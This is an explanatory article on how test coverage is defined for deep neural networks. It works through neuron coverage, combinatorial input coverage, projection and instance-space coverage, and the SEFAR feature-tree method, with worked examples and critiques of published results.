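# How test coverage is defined for deep neural networks

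## What test coverage measures and why neural networks need their own definitions

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary software engineering, it usually means the share of a program's lines or branches that ran at least once during testing, and engineers use it to judge whether they have tested enough. Deep neural networks learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so engineers learn little about them by counting executed lines. Since 2017, researchers have proposed dozens of other things to count.

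Coverage definitions use the same vocabulary regardless of what they count. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists the things to exercise, called coverage items, and defines when a test exercises each one. The test suite is the set of inputs on which testers run the network. The coverage score is the share of items that the suite exercises, or a plain count or magnitude where no total exists. Coverage does not measure whether the network's outputs are correct. To check that, testers need an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right, such as a human label or agreement with other networks that do the same task. A wrong output is a failure, and the defect in the data, the training or the network that causes it is a fault.

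### How a feed-forward network computes its output

Researchers designed most coverage criteria for feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a chain of layers in one direction. The input layer holds the input itself, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Every neuron in the next layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. An activation function then turns the sum into the neuron's output, its activation. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

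activation = max(0, bias + sum of weight × input)

Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer. The output layer does not apply ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, and all its biases are zero. Call the neurons of its first hidden layer A, B and C, and those of its second hidden layer D, E and F. Before the ReLU, the sums in the first hidden layer are

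A = 4p + q, B = −2q, C = q − p.

For the input (0, 1) these come to 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The same arithmetic with the next set of weights gives 3, −2 and 8 for D, E and F, so the activations are 3, 0 and 8. Four of the six hidden neurons are active on this input, and B and E are not.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Suppose a program sounds an alarm when the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4) is true. The decision has three conditions, and Sun and colleagues use it to compare coverage criteria on four tests.

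| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once. Test 2 achieves that alone, because it triggers the alarm. Branch coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 2. Those two tests also happen to give each condition both of its values, but they would miss a serious mistake. If the programmer had written only "c ≠ 4" and forgotten the rest, both tests would produce the same outcomes as they do with the correct code.

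Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision flips. Tests 3 and 4 isolate b = 0 in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate c ≠ 4. MC/DC therefore needs only four tests, while trying every combination would take eight, and test 3 exposes the forgotten conditions. Guidance for avionics software uses MC/DC for the most critical applications. But full MC/DC does not prove that code is correct. If a programmer wrote a > 3 but needed a > 30, the code could still pass all four tests if they set a only to 0 or 50.

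### Why code coverage does not carry over

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured line coverage for 15 neural networks, trained on tasks that included recognising digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of Python code in each network, and for most networks a single input was enough. In contrast, only 0.3% to 33.1% of a network's neurons had an activation above 0.75 on at least one of the ten inputs (after scaling, where layers had different ranges). This share is called neuron coverage, and it was the first coverage criterion for deep networks.

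The small network above shows why neural networks need their own definitions of coverage. Its code multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU in the same order for every input. The only branch is inside the ReLU, which either keeps a sum or replaces it with zero. All neurons share that code, and the input (0, 1) takes both branches because A is positive and B is negative. The branch has a single condition, so MC/DC is complete too, and one test has satisfied every code criterion in the previous section. If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the network would become useless, but its code would be unchanged and the input (0, 1) would still run every line. Code coverage doesn't measure what the network learned, because that is stored in the weights.

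Pei and colleagues conclude from their comparison that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure than line coverage of how thorough a test suite is. Their figures show only that line coverage reaches its maximum immediately, while neuron coverage can still rise. This does not establish that neuron coverage tracks anything a tester cares about.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) proposes that a coverage criterion for neural networks should ensure that at least one test exercises each part of the network's internal decision-making structure. It is hard to say what counts as a part, because nobody decides in advance what a neuron should respond to, whereas a programmer writes a line of code for a purpose that is usually clear from reading it. Testers of ordinary programs can also ignore the code and divide up the inputs according to a written specification. Networks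 do not come with one, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 studies. Anyone who defines coverage for a network must therefore choose which items to cover, and in doing so make an assumption about which differences between inputs matter.

### The general form of a criterion

Every criterion combines a set of coverage items, a rule for when tests cover an item, and a way of totalling. Write O for the set of items and T for the test suite. In the form that Sun and colleagues use, the score is

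score(T) = (number of items in O that tests in T cover) ÷ (number of items in O).

The rule may apply to one test at a time, as in statement coverage, or to a pair of tests, as in MC/DC. If the items are the small network's six hidden neurons and a test covers a neuron by activating it, the input (0, 1) covers four of them, or 67%.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a looser definition, in which each item receives a number instead of a yes or no, and the score is the sum of those numbers, sometimes divided by the number of items. This definition also includes criteria that measure how widely activations spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that not every such score should be called coverage. They require that adding tests never lowers the score, that the order of the tests doesn't matter,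 and that the score has a known maximum.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a criterion that scores a test suite by the variance of its activations. Two tests give one neuron the activations +10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the suite still exercises everything it did before. If the score instead ignores any test that fails to raise it, the result depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +10 and −10 gives a final score of 100, while starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5. Measuring the share of items covered avoids both problems, because a new test can only add to the covered items. They allow that a continuous measure, such as one based on volume, might also meet the first two requirements.

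Dividing by the number of items can make a full score unattainable, because some items may be infeasible, meaning that no input can exercise them. Suppose the items are the eight on/off patterns of neurons A, B and C. B is active only if q is negative, and C is then active only if p is lower than q. But in that case 4p + q is negative and A is off, so no input makes all three active. The highest attainable score is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. One of the seven feasible patterns, all three neurons off, occurs only at the exact input (0, 0), which random testing would almost never find.

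In a network this small, a few lines of algebra show whether an item is impossible to cover or just rarely covered. In a large network, testers who fail to cover an item usually cannot tell which it is. When Pei and colleagues timed how long their tool took to reach 100% neuron coverage, they left out the fully connected layers, explaining that some neurons there were very hard to activate.

The opposite problem is saturation, which occurs when a few tests bring a criterion's score near the maximum, so that it no longer distinguishes between test suites. Line coverage of a network saturates after one input. Neuron coverage can saturate nearly as fast. In the small network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) together activate all six hidden neurons, so a suite of these two tests scores 100% and adding more tests cannot raise the score. Sun and colleagues observe that a few training inputs can have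 the same effect in networks of realistic size.

The usual remedy is a stronger criterion. Sun and colleagues define one criterion as weaker than another if every test suite that fully satisfies the second also fully satisfies the first. Branch coverage is weaker than MC/DC in this sense. The relation is useful, but it compares only complete scores, so it does not establish whether 80% on one criterion is worth more than 60% on another, and it does not take failures into account. Infeasible items also distort it. The criterion with eight on/off patterns can never reach 100%, so every other criterion is weaker than it by definition, including criteria that have nothing to do with neurons A, B and C.

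Stronger criteria also take more computation to satisfy. Sun and colleagues cite one that divides the input space into small boxes and requires a test in each. Full coverage is intractable under that criterion, and they present their own criteria, which adapt MC/DC to networks, as a compromise between it and neuron coverage.

### What testers use a score for

Guo and colleagues distinguish three uses of test coverage. The oldest is to judge whether a test suite has exercised enough, and which of two suites has exercised more. The second is to guide the generation of new tests. A program alters existing inputs, runs them through the network and keeps those that cover something new as starting points for further alterations. This assumes that wider coverage makes failures more likely to surface. The third is to choose which inputs to label. Testers often have a large pool of inputs and too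 little money to have people label them all, so they send only those that add most to coverage. One common procedure ranks inputs by how much each covers on its own. Another repeatedly picks the input that covers the most items still uncovered.

These uses require different things of a criterion. Judging a suite requires a known maximum, or at least comparable scores. Steering a generator requires only a signal that rises when an input does something new, and Kim and colleagues accept that a measure without a maximum can still work for this purpose. Using coverage to choose which inputs to label is worthwhile only if the inputs that add coverage are also the ones on which the network tends to fail, or the ones that best represent the pool.

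### Where the coverage items come from

Coverage criteria for neural networks fall into five families according to where the list of coverage items comes from. That source determines what a tester learns from a gap. A tester who finds that fog at night is missing knows which images to collect, but one who finds a neuron that never became active knows that something is missing without having a description of it.

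| Family | Source of the items | Example of an item | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input coverage | A description of the inputs by named factors and their values | Night, rain and a partly hidden pedestrian together | No test shows this situation |
| Structural coverage | The network's neurons and their activations | Neuron B is active | No test put this part of the network into this state |
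| Proxy-model coverage | A simpler second model, fitted to the data or to the network's activations | One region of a latent space, a space of learned coordinates for the inputs | No test falls in this region of the second model |
| Concept coverage | Directions in the network's activation space that stand for concepts | A strong reading along the direction for one concept | No test evoked this concept strongly |
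| Output coverage | The network's possible outputs | The labels "dog" and "bicycle" together | No test concerns this output |

Many methods combine features from several rows. We classify each one by the source of its coverage items, regardless of how testers make the inputs. CAGFuzz and GENFUZZER, two tools in the survey by Guo and colleagues, create new images with generative models, but they select which images to keep using neuron measurements, so they use structural coverage. LV-CIT, a method for networks that assign several labels to one image, assembles test images from objects whose labels are already known, but its items are combinations of labels, so it uses output coverage.

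The rule also separates methods that start from the same data, such as a network's internal states. DeepStellar condenses the internal states of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, into a simpler model made of states and transitions. Its items are those states and transitions, so it belongs to the proxy family. *RACC* (2026), a set of criteria for the safety testing of large language models, also starts from internal states, but its items are concepts. It uses a small calibration set of harmful prompts to extract directions from the internal states, then scores how strongly test prompts register along those directions, singly and in combination.

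### Sorting by access and by size

Guo and colleagues sort coverage criteria by what access to the model they require. White-box criteria need the model's weights or gradients, grey-box criteria need internal values such as activations but no weights or gradients, and black-box criteria need only inputs and outputs. Their survey covers 89 studies from October 2017 to April 2025. Of the 79 criteria listed in its tables, 58 (73.4%) are grey-box, 11 (13.9%) are white-box and 10 (12.7%) are black-box.

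Sorting criteria by access shows testers which ones they can compute, and a tester who reaches a model only through a vendor's interface is limited to black-box criteria. But access is a poor guide to what a score means. The ten black-box criteria belong to three different families: two take their items from a learned latent space, three map driving scenarios by their features, and five concern classes, decision boundaries or combinations of labels. The access labels are also applied inconsistently. Pei and colleagues describe DeepXplore as white-box testing, and the tool does use gradients to generate its tests, but neuron coverage needs only the activations, so it is grey-box by the survey's definition.

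Ren and colleagues, who tested seven criteria on transformer language models, instead group criteria by the size of the structural unit: a single neuron, a combination of neurons within one layer, or a combination across layers. The size of the unit determines the number of items to cover. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 items if each neuron counts once. If pairs count, it has nearly two million, because there are 499,500 pairs with four on/off states each. Ren and colleagues used this growth to rule out criteria that would need too much computation on a language model.

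Guo and colleagues apply a similar scale to the 48 criteria for feed-forward networks that are based on the model's internals. Of these, 35.4% concern paths across layers, 33.3% single neurons, 27.1% layers and 4.2% connections between neurons. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), written for the testing tool DeepConcolic, divides criteria more coarsely into structural and high-level ones.

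Criteria whose items are weather conditions or output classes don't fit on a scale of unit sizes, and surveys disagree about where to put even some structural criteria. Importance-driven coverage selects the neurons that contribute most to a decision, groups each neuron's activations into clusters, and counts combinations of clusters. Ren and colleagues classify it as a single-neuron criterion, while Guo and colleagues classify it as a layer criterion. Surprise coverage measures how far a test's activations are from those of the training data and counts the intervals of that distance that the suite has reached. Guo and colleagues classify it as a path criterion, while Ren and colleagues call it non-structural because it ignores individual elements of the network. It is structural when classified by the source of its items, because they come from the network's activations.

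## Input coverage from a description of the operating conditions

Input coverage measures how many of the conditions in which a network will operate appear in a test suite, so a tester can calculate it without access to the network. The tester writes an input model, which lists the factors that describe an input and the possible values of each. For a camera system that detects pedestrians, the factors might be weather, light, road type, traffic and how much of the pedestrian is visible. Every test image has one value for each factor, and the coverage score depends on which values, or combinations of values, the test suite contains.

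### Building an input model

The idea comes from ordinary software testing. The textbook chapter *Input Space Partitioning* describes dividing the possible inputs into blocks so that each input belongs to exactly one block. Testers also call these blocks equivalence classes, because they assume that any test in a block is as good as any other. If that is true, one test per block is enough.

These rules are easy to follow for the number of lanes on a road but harder for the weather. If the values are "sunny", "rain" and "fog", an image of a foggy road in the rain belongs to two blocks, and an image of snow belongs to none. The tester can make rain and fog separate factors and add a value for snow, but each change makes the model larger. For a factor on a continuous scale, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the tester also has to choose cut points that divide the scale into blocks.

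In ordinary software, testers add tests at boundary values, the inputs on either side of a cut point, because mistakes such as writing > instead of ≥ cause errors there. The cut points come from a specification. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) notes that early methods for testing boundary values needed a specification and offered no automated way to find the boundaries. A tester who divides distance at 10 metres for a neural network has often chosen 10 because it is a round number, and the network's behaviour may change at 7 metres or at 23.

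### t-way coverage

A suite can include every kind of weather and every kind of light and still contain no image of fog at night. To find such gaps, testers count combinations. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define t-way coverage as

t-way coverage = (valid combinations of t factor values that appear in at least one test) ÷ (all valid combinations of t factor values).

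The word "valid" excludes infeasible items from the total. If there are k factors with v values each and no infeasible combinations, the total is the number of ways to choose t of the k factors, multiplied by v to the power t.

If each of the five factors in the pedestrian example has four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 complete combinations. There are ten ways to choose two factors, with 16 value pairs for each choice, so 2-way coverage requires only 160 pairs. A single test contains ten of these pairs, so a suite needs at least 160 ÷ 10 = 16 tests. The following 16 tests cover all the pairs. Each cell is one test and gives its values for road type, traffic and visibility, in that order.

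| | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Weather 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Weather 3 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Weather 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

For any two of the five factors, each of the 16 value pairs occurs exactly once. Sixteen tests with randomly chosen values would cover only about 64% of the pairs on average. The same 16 tests look much less thorough when t is larger:

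| t | Items | Fewest tests for full coverage | Score of the 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 160 | 16 | 100% |
| 3 | 640 | 64 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 256 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.6% |

A t-way score therefore means little unless the tester also reports t and the input model. Testers usually keep t small because in ordinary software, as Cody and colleagues note, interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. Testers can't assume the same of a learned function. Cody and colleagues also warn that a network's failures may not be reproducible as a program's are, so testing each combination once may not be enough.

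### Dividing the raw input space into boxes

A tester could use the raw input values instead of choosing factors. For an image, each pixel becomes a factor, and the tester divides its brightness range into intervals. These intervals split the input space into small boxes, and full coverage requires a test in each box.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give an example with inputs made of three numbers, each between 0 and 3. Cutting each range into three equal intervals produces 27 boxes. Their six data points fall into three of the boxes, so coverage is 3/27, or about 11%.

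The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input values. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if the tester only distinguishes dark pixels from light ones, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶, which is more images than any test suite could contain. Sun and colleagues add that reaching full coverage under a criterion of this kind is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

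The boxes also poorly describe what matters in an image. Almost all of them contain meaningless speckle. Shifting a digit by one pixel puts it in a different box, although a person would see no important difference. Named factors reduce the number of items because somebody has already decided which differences to ignore.

### Weights and projections

Even with named factors, covering every complete combination soon becomes impossible. Cheng and colleagues consider 20 factors with three values each, which gives 3,486,784,401 combinations. Their k-projection coverage counts combinations of only k factors at a time, as t-way coverage does. This gives 1,710 combinations for pairs and 30,780 for triples. They print 10,260 for triples, which counts nine combinations for each choice of three factors instead of 27.

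They also let experts give each value a weight, which determines how many tests it needs. They multiply the weights of the values in a combination to find how many tests the combination needs. Tests beyond that number add nothing to the score.

In the example with six data points, three points share one box, two share another and one is alone. If every value has weight 2, the nine single values require 18 tests in total. The three boxes have no value in common, so they contribute 2, 2 and 1 tests for each of the three factors, and the score is 15/18, or 83%. Each pair of values requires four tests, so the 27 pairs require 108. The boxes contribute 3, 2 and 1 tests for each pair of factors, and the score falls to 18/108, or 17%.

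Cheng and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the smallest suite when k is 1 and the factors are unconstrained. When k is 3, even deciding whether one new test can raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard. Their tool therefore adds scenarios one at a time, using an integer-programming solver to find the one that raises coverage the most.

Cheng and colleagues tried the tool on a system that detects the car in front. The six factors were weather (three values), straight or curved lane, one or two lanes, current lane, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is oncoming traffic. These produce 96 combinations and 70 pairs of values. One pair is infeasible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, the tool generated six more in a driving simulator, and the 11 images together covered the remaining 69 pairs. They did not report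 whether the new images made the detector fail.

### Input models for images

Cody and colleagues measured failures using MNIST digits. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, one of four brightness levels, and one of 25 regions in a learned latent space. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and then tested it on rotated ones, 10,000 at each angle. At each angle, they separated the images whose pairs of factor values all occur among the upright digits from those with at least one new pair.

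| Rotation | Accuracy, no new pairs | Accuracy, at least one new pair | Images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

The network was less accurate on images with a new pair at every rotation angle, so this method can help a tester choose difficult images. But rotation also reduced accuracy on images without any new pair, from 96% to 21%. The input model has no factor for rotation, so rotated images can count as familiar even when the network misclassifies them.

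To compare whole data sets, Cody and colleagues use set difference combinatorial coverage, the share of value combinations in one data set that are absent from another. The share of value pairs in the rotated images that were absent from the upright ones stayed between 5% and 10%, with no clear trend, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse measure, the share of pairs in the upright images that were absent from the rotated ones, rose from 4% to 28% as the error increased. This correlation disappeared when they removed the latent-space factor, which they had added because it responds to rotation.

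Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who had argued that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. But Li and colleagues were criticising criteria computed inside the network, so a correlation for input factors does not refute their argument. The experiment does suggest that input coverage can correlate with errors if the input model includes a factor related to their cause.

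Testers can apply the same counts to training data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports an earlier finding by Lanus and colleagues that a data set with greater combinatorial coverage produced a better model.

### Driving scenarios as points on a map

Driving scenarios have many numerical features, such as speed, the number of right turns and the total angle of the bends. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) plot each scenario as a point on a two-dimensional map, called the instance space, and measure coverage by area instead of dividing each feature into intervals.

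They begin by grouping similar features and selecting the set that best predicts whether a scenario ends safely. They then project the scenarios onto the map so that each selected feature, and the outcome, changes as steadily as possible in one direction. To find out how large the map could be, they combine the minimum and maximum values of all the features, discard combinations that contradict strong correlations in the data, and draw an outline around the rest. The score is

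instance-space coverage = (area the test suite occupies) ÷ (area inside the outline).

The outline depends on the existing tests. If a suite never combines high speed with sharp bends, those features may appear negatively correlated, and the method could discard the missing combination as implausible. The map also requires outcomes, so a tester has to run the scenarios before measuring their coverage, whereas a plain t-way score needs only the description.

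Neelofar and Aleti tested the method on 28,964 scenarios for the Baidu Apollo driving system and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. About 45% of the scenarios in each set led to a failure, such as a collision or leaving the lane. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each set, varying the share of failures from 5% to 75%. Coverage correlated only moderately with the number of failures, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The total area that a sample occupied correlated very weakly with the number of failures.

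One measure, the area of the region where failures predominate, did correlate strongly and significantly in both sets. Some correlation is expected, because the measure is calculated from the failures themselves, and a sample with more failing scenarios will tend to fill more of the failing region. A tester can use the measure to see how varied the failures are, but not to predict before testing which suite will find more of them.

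The map takes under 50 seconds to compute for 10,000 scenarios and shows the tester where the gaps are. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also applies instance space analysis to driving tests.

### Input models for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of weather or road type, so testers choose factors to suit the task. *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks* (Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad, 2024) describes a sentence by the emotions of its verbs, adjectives, adverbs and nouns. The possible values are joy, anger, sadness, fear and surprise, and nouns can also be "neutral".

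They count 1,296 complete combinations, as if all four factors had six values, but their own definitions give 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 750. Their formula also gives 216 pairs, but only 165 are possible under the definitions, so the highest attainable 2-way score would be 76%.

Karbasizadeh and colleagues looked for combinations missing from sets of 200 tweets, such as a sad verb and a joyful adverb in the same sentence. They asked the language model Claude 3 Opus to write sentences containing the missing combinations. Six emotion classifiers then voted on the label for each new sentence, with votes weighted in proportion to each classifier's accuracy. Coverage rose by 16% on average, and the accuracy of the tested model fell by 6.5%.

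They conclude that the criterion is valid because the added tests revealed more failures, but the increase could have other causes. Sentences with mixed emotions are often ambiguous, and the six classifiers may have labelled some of them wrongly. A language model's sentences may also be harder for a classifier trained on tweets, whatever emotions they combine. Comparing the new sentences with an equal number of generated sentences that fill no coverage gap would help isolate the effect of coverage.

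Other testers start from a list of capabilities. In *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Model*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) generate sentences for separate linguistic capabilities and use them to test models that classify sentiment or detect hate speech. Their tool found more failures than earlier techniques for 22 of 25 capabilities. The capabilities act as the values of a single factor, so a test suite can cover every capability without testing any two together.

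Safety benchmarks for language models often sort prompts by category of harm, such as fraud or weapons. A benchmark with ten categories and 100 prompts for each, all direct requests in English, has full coverage of the categories. If the input model also includes five languages and four styles of request, there are 110 value pairs, and the 1,000 prompts cover 21 of them, or 19%. A suite of 50 well-chosen prompts could cover all 110. However, the 1,000 prompts would give a more precise failure rate for direct requests in English, and coverage does not measure that precision.

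### SEFAR: a tree of features that can grow

A fixed input model contains only the factors its author thought of. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses generative models to vary known features and look for new ones. It starts with a requirement, which consists of a condition and a required behaviour, and images on which the network already meets that requirement. For example, if another vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead, the car must not accelerate.

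An expert then draws up trees of features that should make no difference to the requirement. One tree has "vehicle in front" at its root, with "type" and "colour" below it. Under "colour" are black, green and blue, followed by a placeholder for colours that nobody has listed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the features to vary, beginning with the most general ones.
2. Ask a diffusion model, which generates and edits images from text instructions, to change one of these features and leave the rest of the scene alone. Run the network on each edited image and keep the images that make it break the requirement.
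3. Show each original and its failing edit to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and ask what changed. Group similar answers, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and report the most common groups as features linked to failure.

The next round drops or postpones features that caused few or no failures and examines the others in more detail. In the driving example, this added teal to the tree as a colour that led to failures.

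Mozumder and colleagues tested networks for three settings: a simulated car, an experimental NASA rover on a campus, and terrain recognition on Mars. For each feature they made ten edits of each of 100 images, which gave 1,000 tests. Automatic checks found that the condition in the requirement still held in 93.4% of edited images on average, with 91.3% for the car, 95.5% for the campus rover and 99.7% for Mars. These results include the main failure rates:

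| Requirement | Feature changed | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light when the lane is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
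| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |

For the campus rover, which had to recognise traffic cones and pedestrians, broader changes to the background also caused more failures than changes to individual details.

On average, 16.3% of tests revealed a failure. This average excludes cases where the initial edits caused no failures, including background changes for four other driving requirements, so it overstates how often the networks failed across everything the researchers tried.

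Mozumder and colleagues argue that changing several features at once makes failures more likely, but the results are mixed. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general. Changing both lighting and traffic light poles made 51.3% of tests fail, which is close to the figure of about 48% expected if the two caused failures independently. These cases give little reason to think that the features interact strongly.

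A change in visual style may also explain the very high failure rates for background changes. The driving network learned from simulated images, and a diffusion model that redraws the background may alter the look of the picture. Mozumder and colleagues checked that the edited images still met the condition in the requirement, but this does not rule out an effect of style. Four requirements had no failures, so edited backgrounds do not disrupt everything the network does.

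The feature trees provide coverage items, but Mozumder and colleagues report failure rates rather than an overall coverage score. A score would be hard to interpret while the trees can still grow. If a suite covers all four colours in a tree and the tool then adds a fifth, teal, coverage drops from 100% to 80% even though the suite has not changed.

### What full input coverage can support

If a suite reaches 100% t-way coverage, its tests include every named condition, in every valid combination of up to t factors. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can understand what was tested and look for missing factors. A buyer can also check the coverage without access to the model, which Cody and colleagues consider a major advantage.

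A tester who concludes from this that the network will work in service is assuming that the input model includes every factor that matters. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain why this assumption is doubtful for systems such as self-driving cars. These systems operate in an open context, an environment that nobody can specify fully in advance. It contains rare situations that designers do not know about, and it changes over time. The coverage score does not show whether a factor is missing. In the MNIST experiment, an input model without the latent-space factor could not have recorded that the digits were rotated.

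Practitioners respond by treating the input model as unfinished. They add factors after failures, or search for them as SEFAR does. Rueß and Burton argue that the whole system should also be able to cope with unknown or changing conditions, and that developers should reduce the remaining uncertainty to an acceptable level. Both approaches are reasonable, but they imply that coverage of the current model cannot establish safety by itself.

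The tester must also assume that inputs with the same factor values lead to the same behaviour. SEFAR's results contradict this. Turning the vehicle into a truck caused a failure in 10.5% of tests, so a single truck image would probably have missed the problem. If the tests were independent, a tester would need about 28 truck images, or about 124 dust storm images, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of that kind.

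Cheng and colleagues' weights partly solve this problem, because a tester can use them to require 28 images of trucks instead of one. However, the right number depends on a failure rate that the tester does not know yet. Cheng and colleagues also suggest combining methods. Input coverage would ensure that the suite includes the important scenarios, and formal verification or adversarial training would address small variations within each. This helps with changes to individual pixels, but less with larger differences that the input model omits, such as the colour of the truck.

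### What safety standards ask of the data

Safety standards support using input models more clearly than they support any particular score. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, highly recommends analysing equivalence classes when deriving test cases, as Cheng and colleagues noted in 2018. The recommendation does not specify which factors to include or what value of t to use.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's systems work as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It asks developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Input coverage can provide evidence about the known ones. Rueß and Burton argue more generally that safety certification has traditionally required a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation, which is impossible in an open context.

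Aviation's established MC/DC requirement concerns program code, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning addresses data and distinguishes completeness from representativeness. A complete data set sufficiently covers the system's intended operating conditions, while a representative one has a distribution similar to that of the inputs the system receives in service. Input coverage concerns only completeness. The 16 tests in the pedestrian example could help to show that a data set is complete, but because they give fog the same weight as clear weather, their pass rate would not estimate how often the system will fail on the road.

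## Coverage of single neurons

A tester who can read a network's activations can define coverage items from them instead of from the network's inputs. The simplest criteria are defined for one neuron at a time. The tester compares the neuron's activation with a fixed threshold, with the values it reached on the training data, or with the activations of the other neurons in its layer.

A layer of four ReLU neurons can illustrate all of these criteria. The table gives each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, then its activations on three tests.

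| Neuron | Training range | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 to 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| X | 0 to 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 2 to 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage in 2017 for their testing tool DeepXplore. The tester chooses a threshold t, and the score is

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one test) ÷ (all neurons).

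With t = 0, all four neurons count as covered and the score is 100%, although Z is active only on test 2. The formula in the paper requires the activation to exceed t on every test, which contradicts the explanation beside it. By that formula, only W and Y would count, and adding a test could lower the score.

Pei and colleagues justify the criterion on the grounds that a neuron with a low activation has little influence on later layers, so a test that leaves it inactive does not exercise it. They also cite findings that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input. They checked this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each digit activated about 84 of the network's 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. Activations therefore depend on what the image shows, but the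 overlap of 46 suggests that many neurons respond to several digits.

DeepXplore generates tests by altering an image that several networks all assign to the same class c. It changes the image in small steps to increase

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (one network's score for c) + λ₂ × (activation of a neuron not yet covered).

The first two terms push one network to disagree with the rest, and DeepXplore treats a disagreement as a likely failure. The last term raises neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues ran the tool three times on MNIST digits with this term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also made the altered images differ from the originals by 7% to 30% more, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. But distance from the original doesn't measure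 how much the altered images differ from one another.

### Thresholds, scaling and the choice of layers

In the small layer, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 lowers neuron coverage to 75%, because Z never exceeds 0.5. Scaling changes the score again. Where layers have different ranges of values, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer on each test:

scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) ÷ (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer).

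| Threshold | Coverage without scaling | Coverage with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% |

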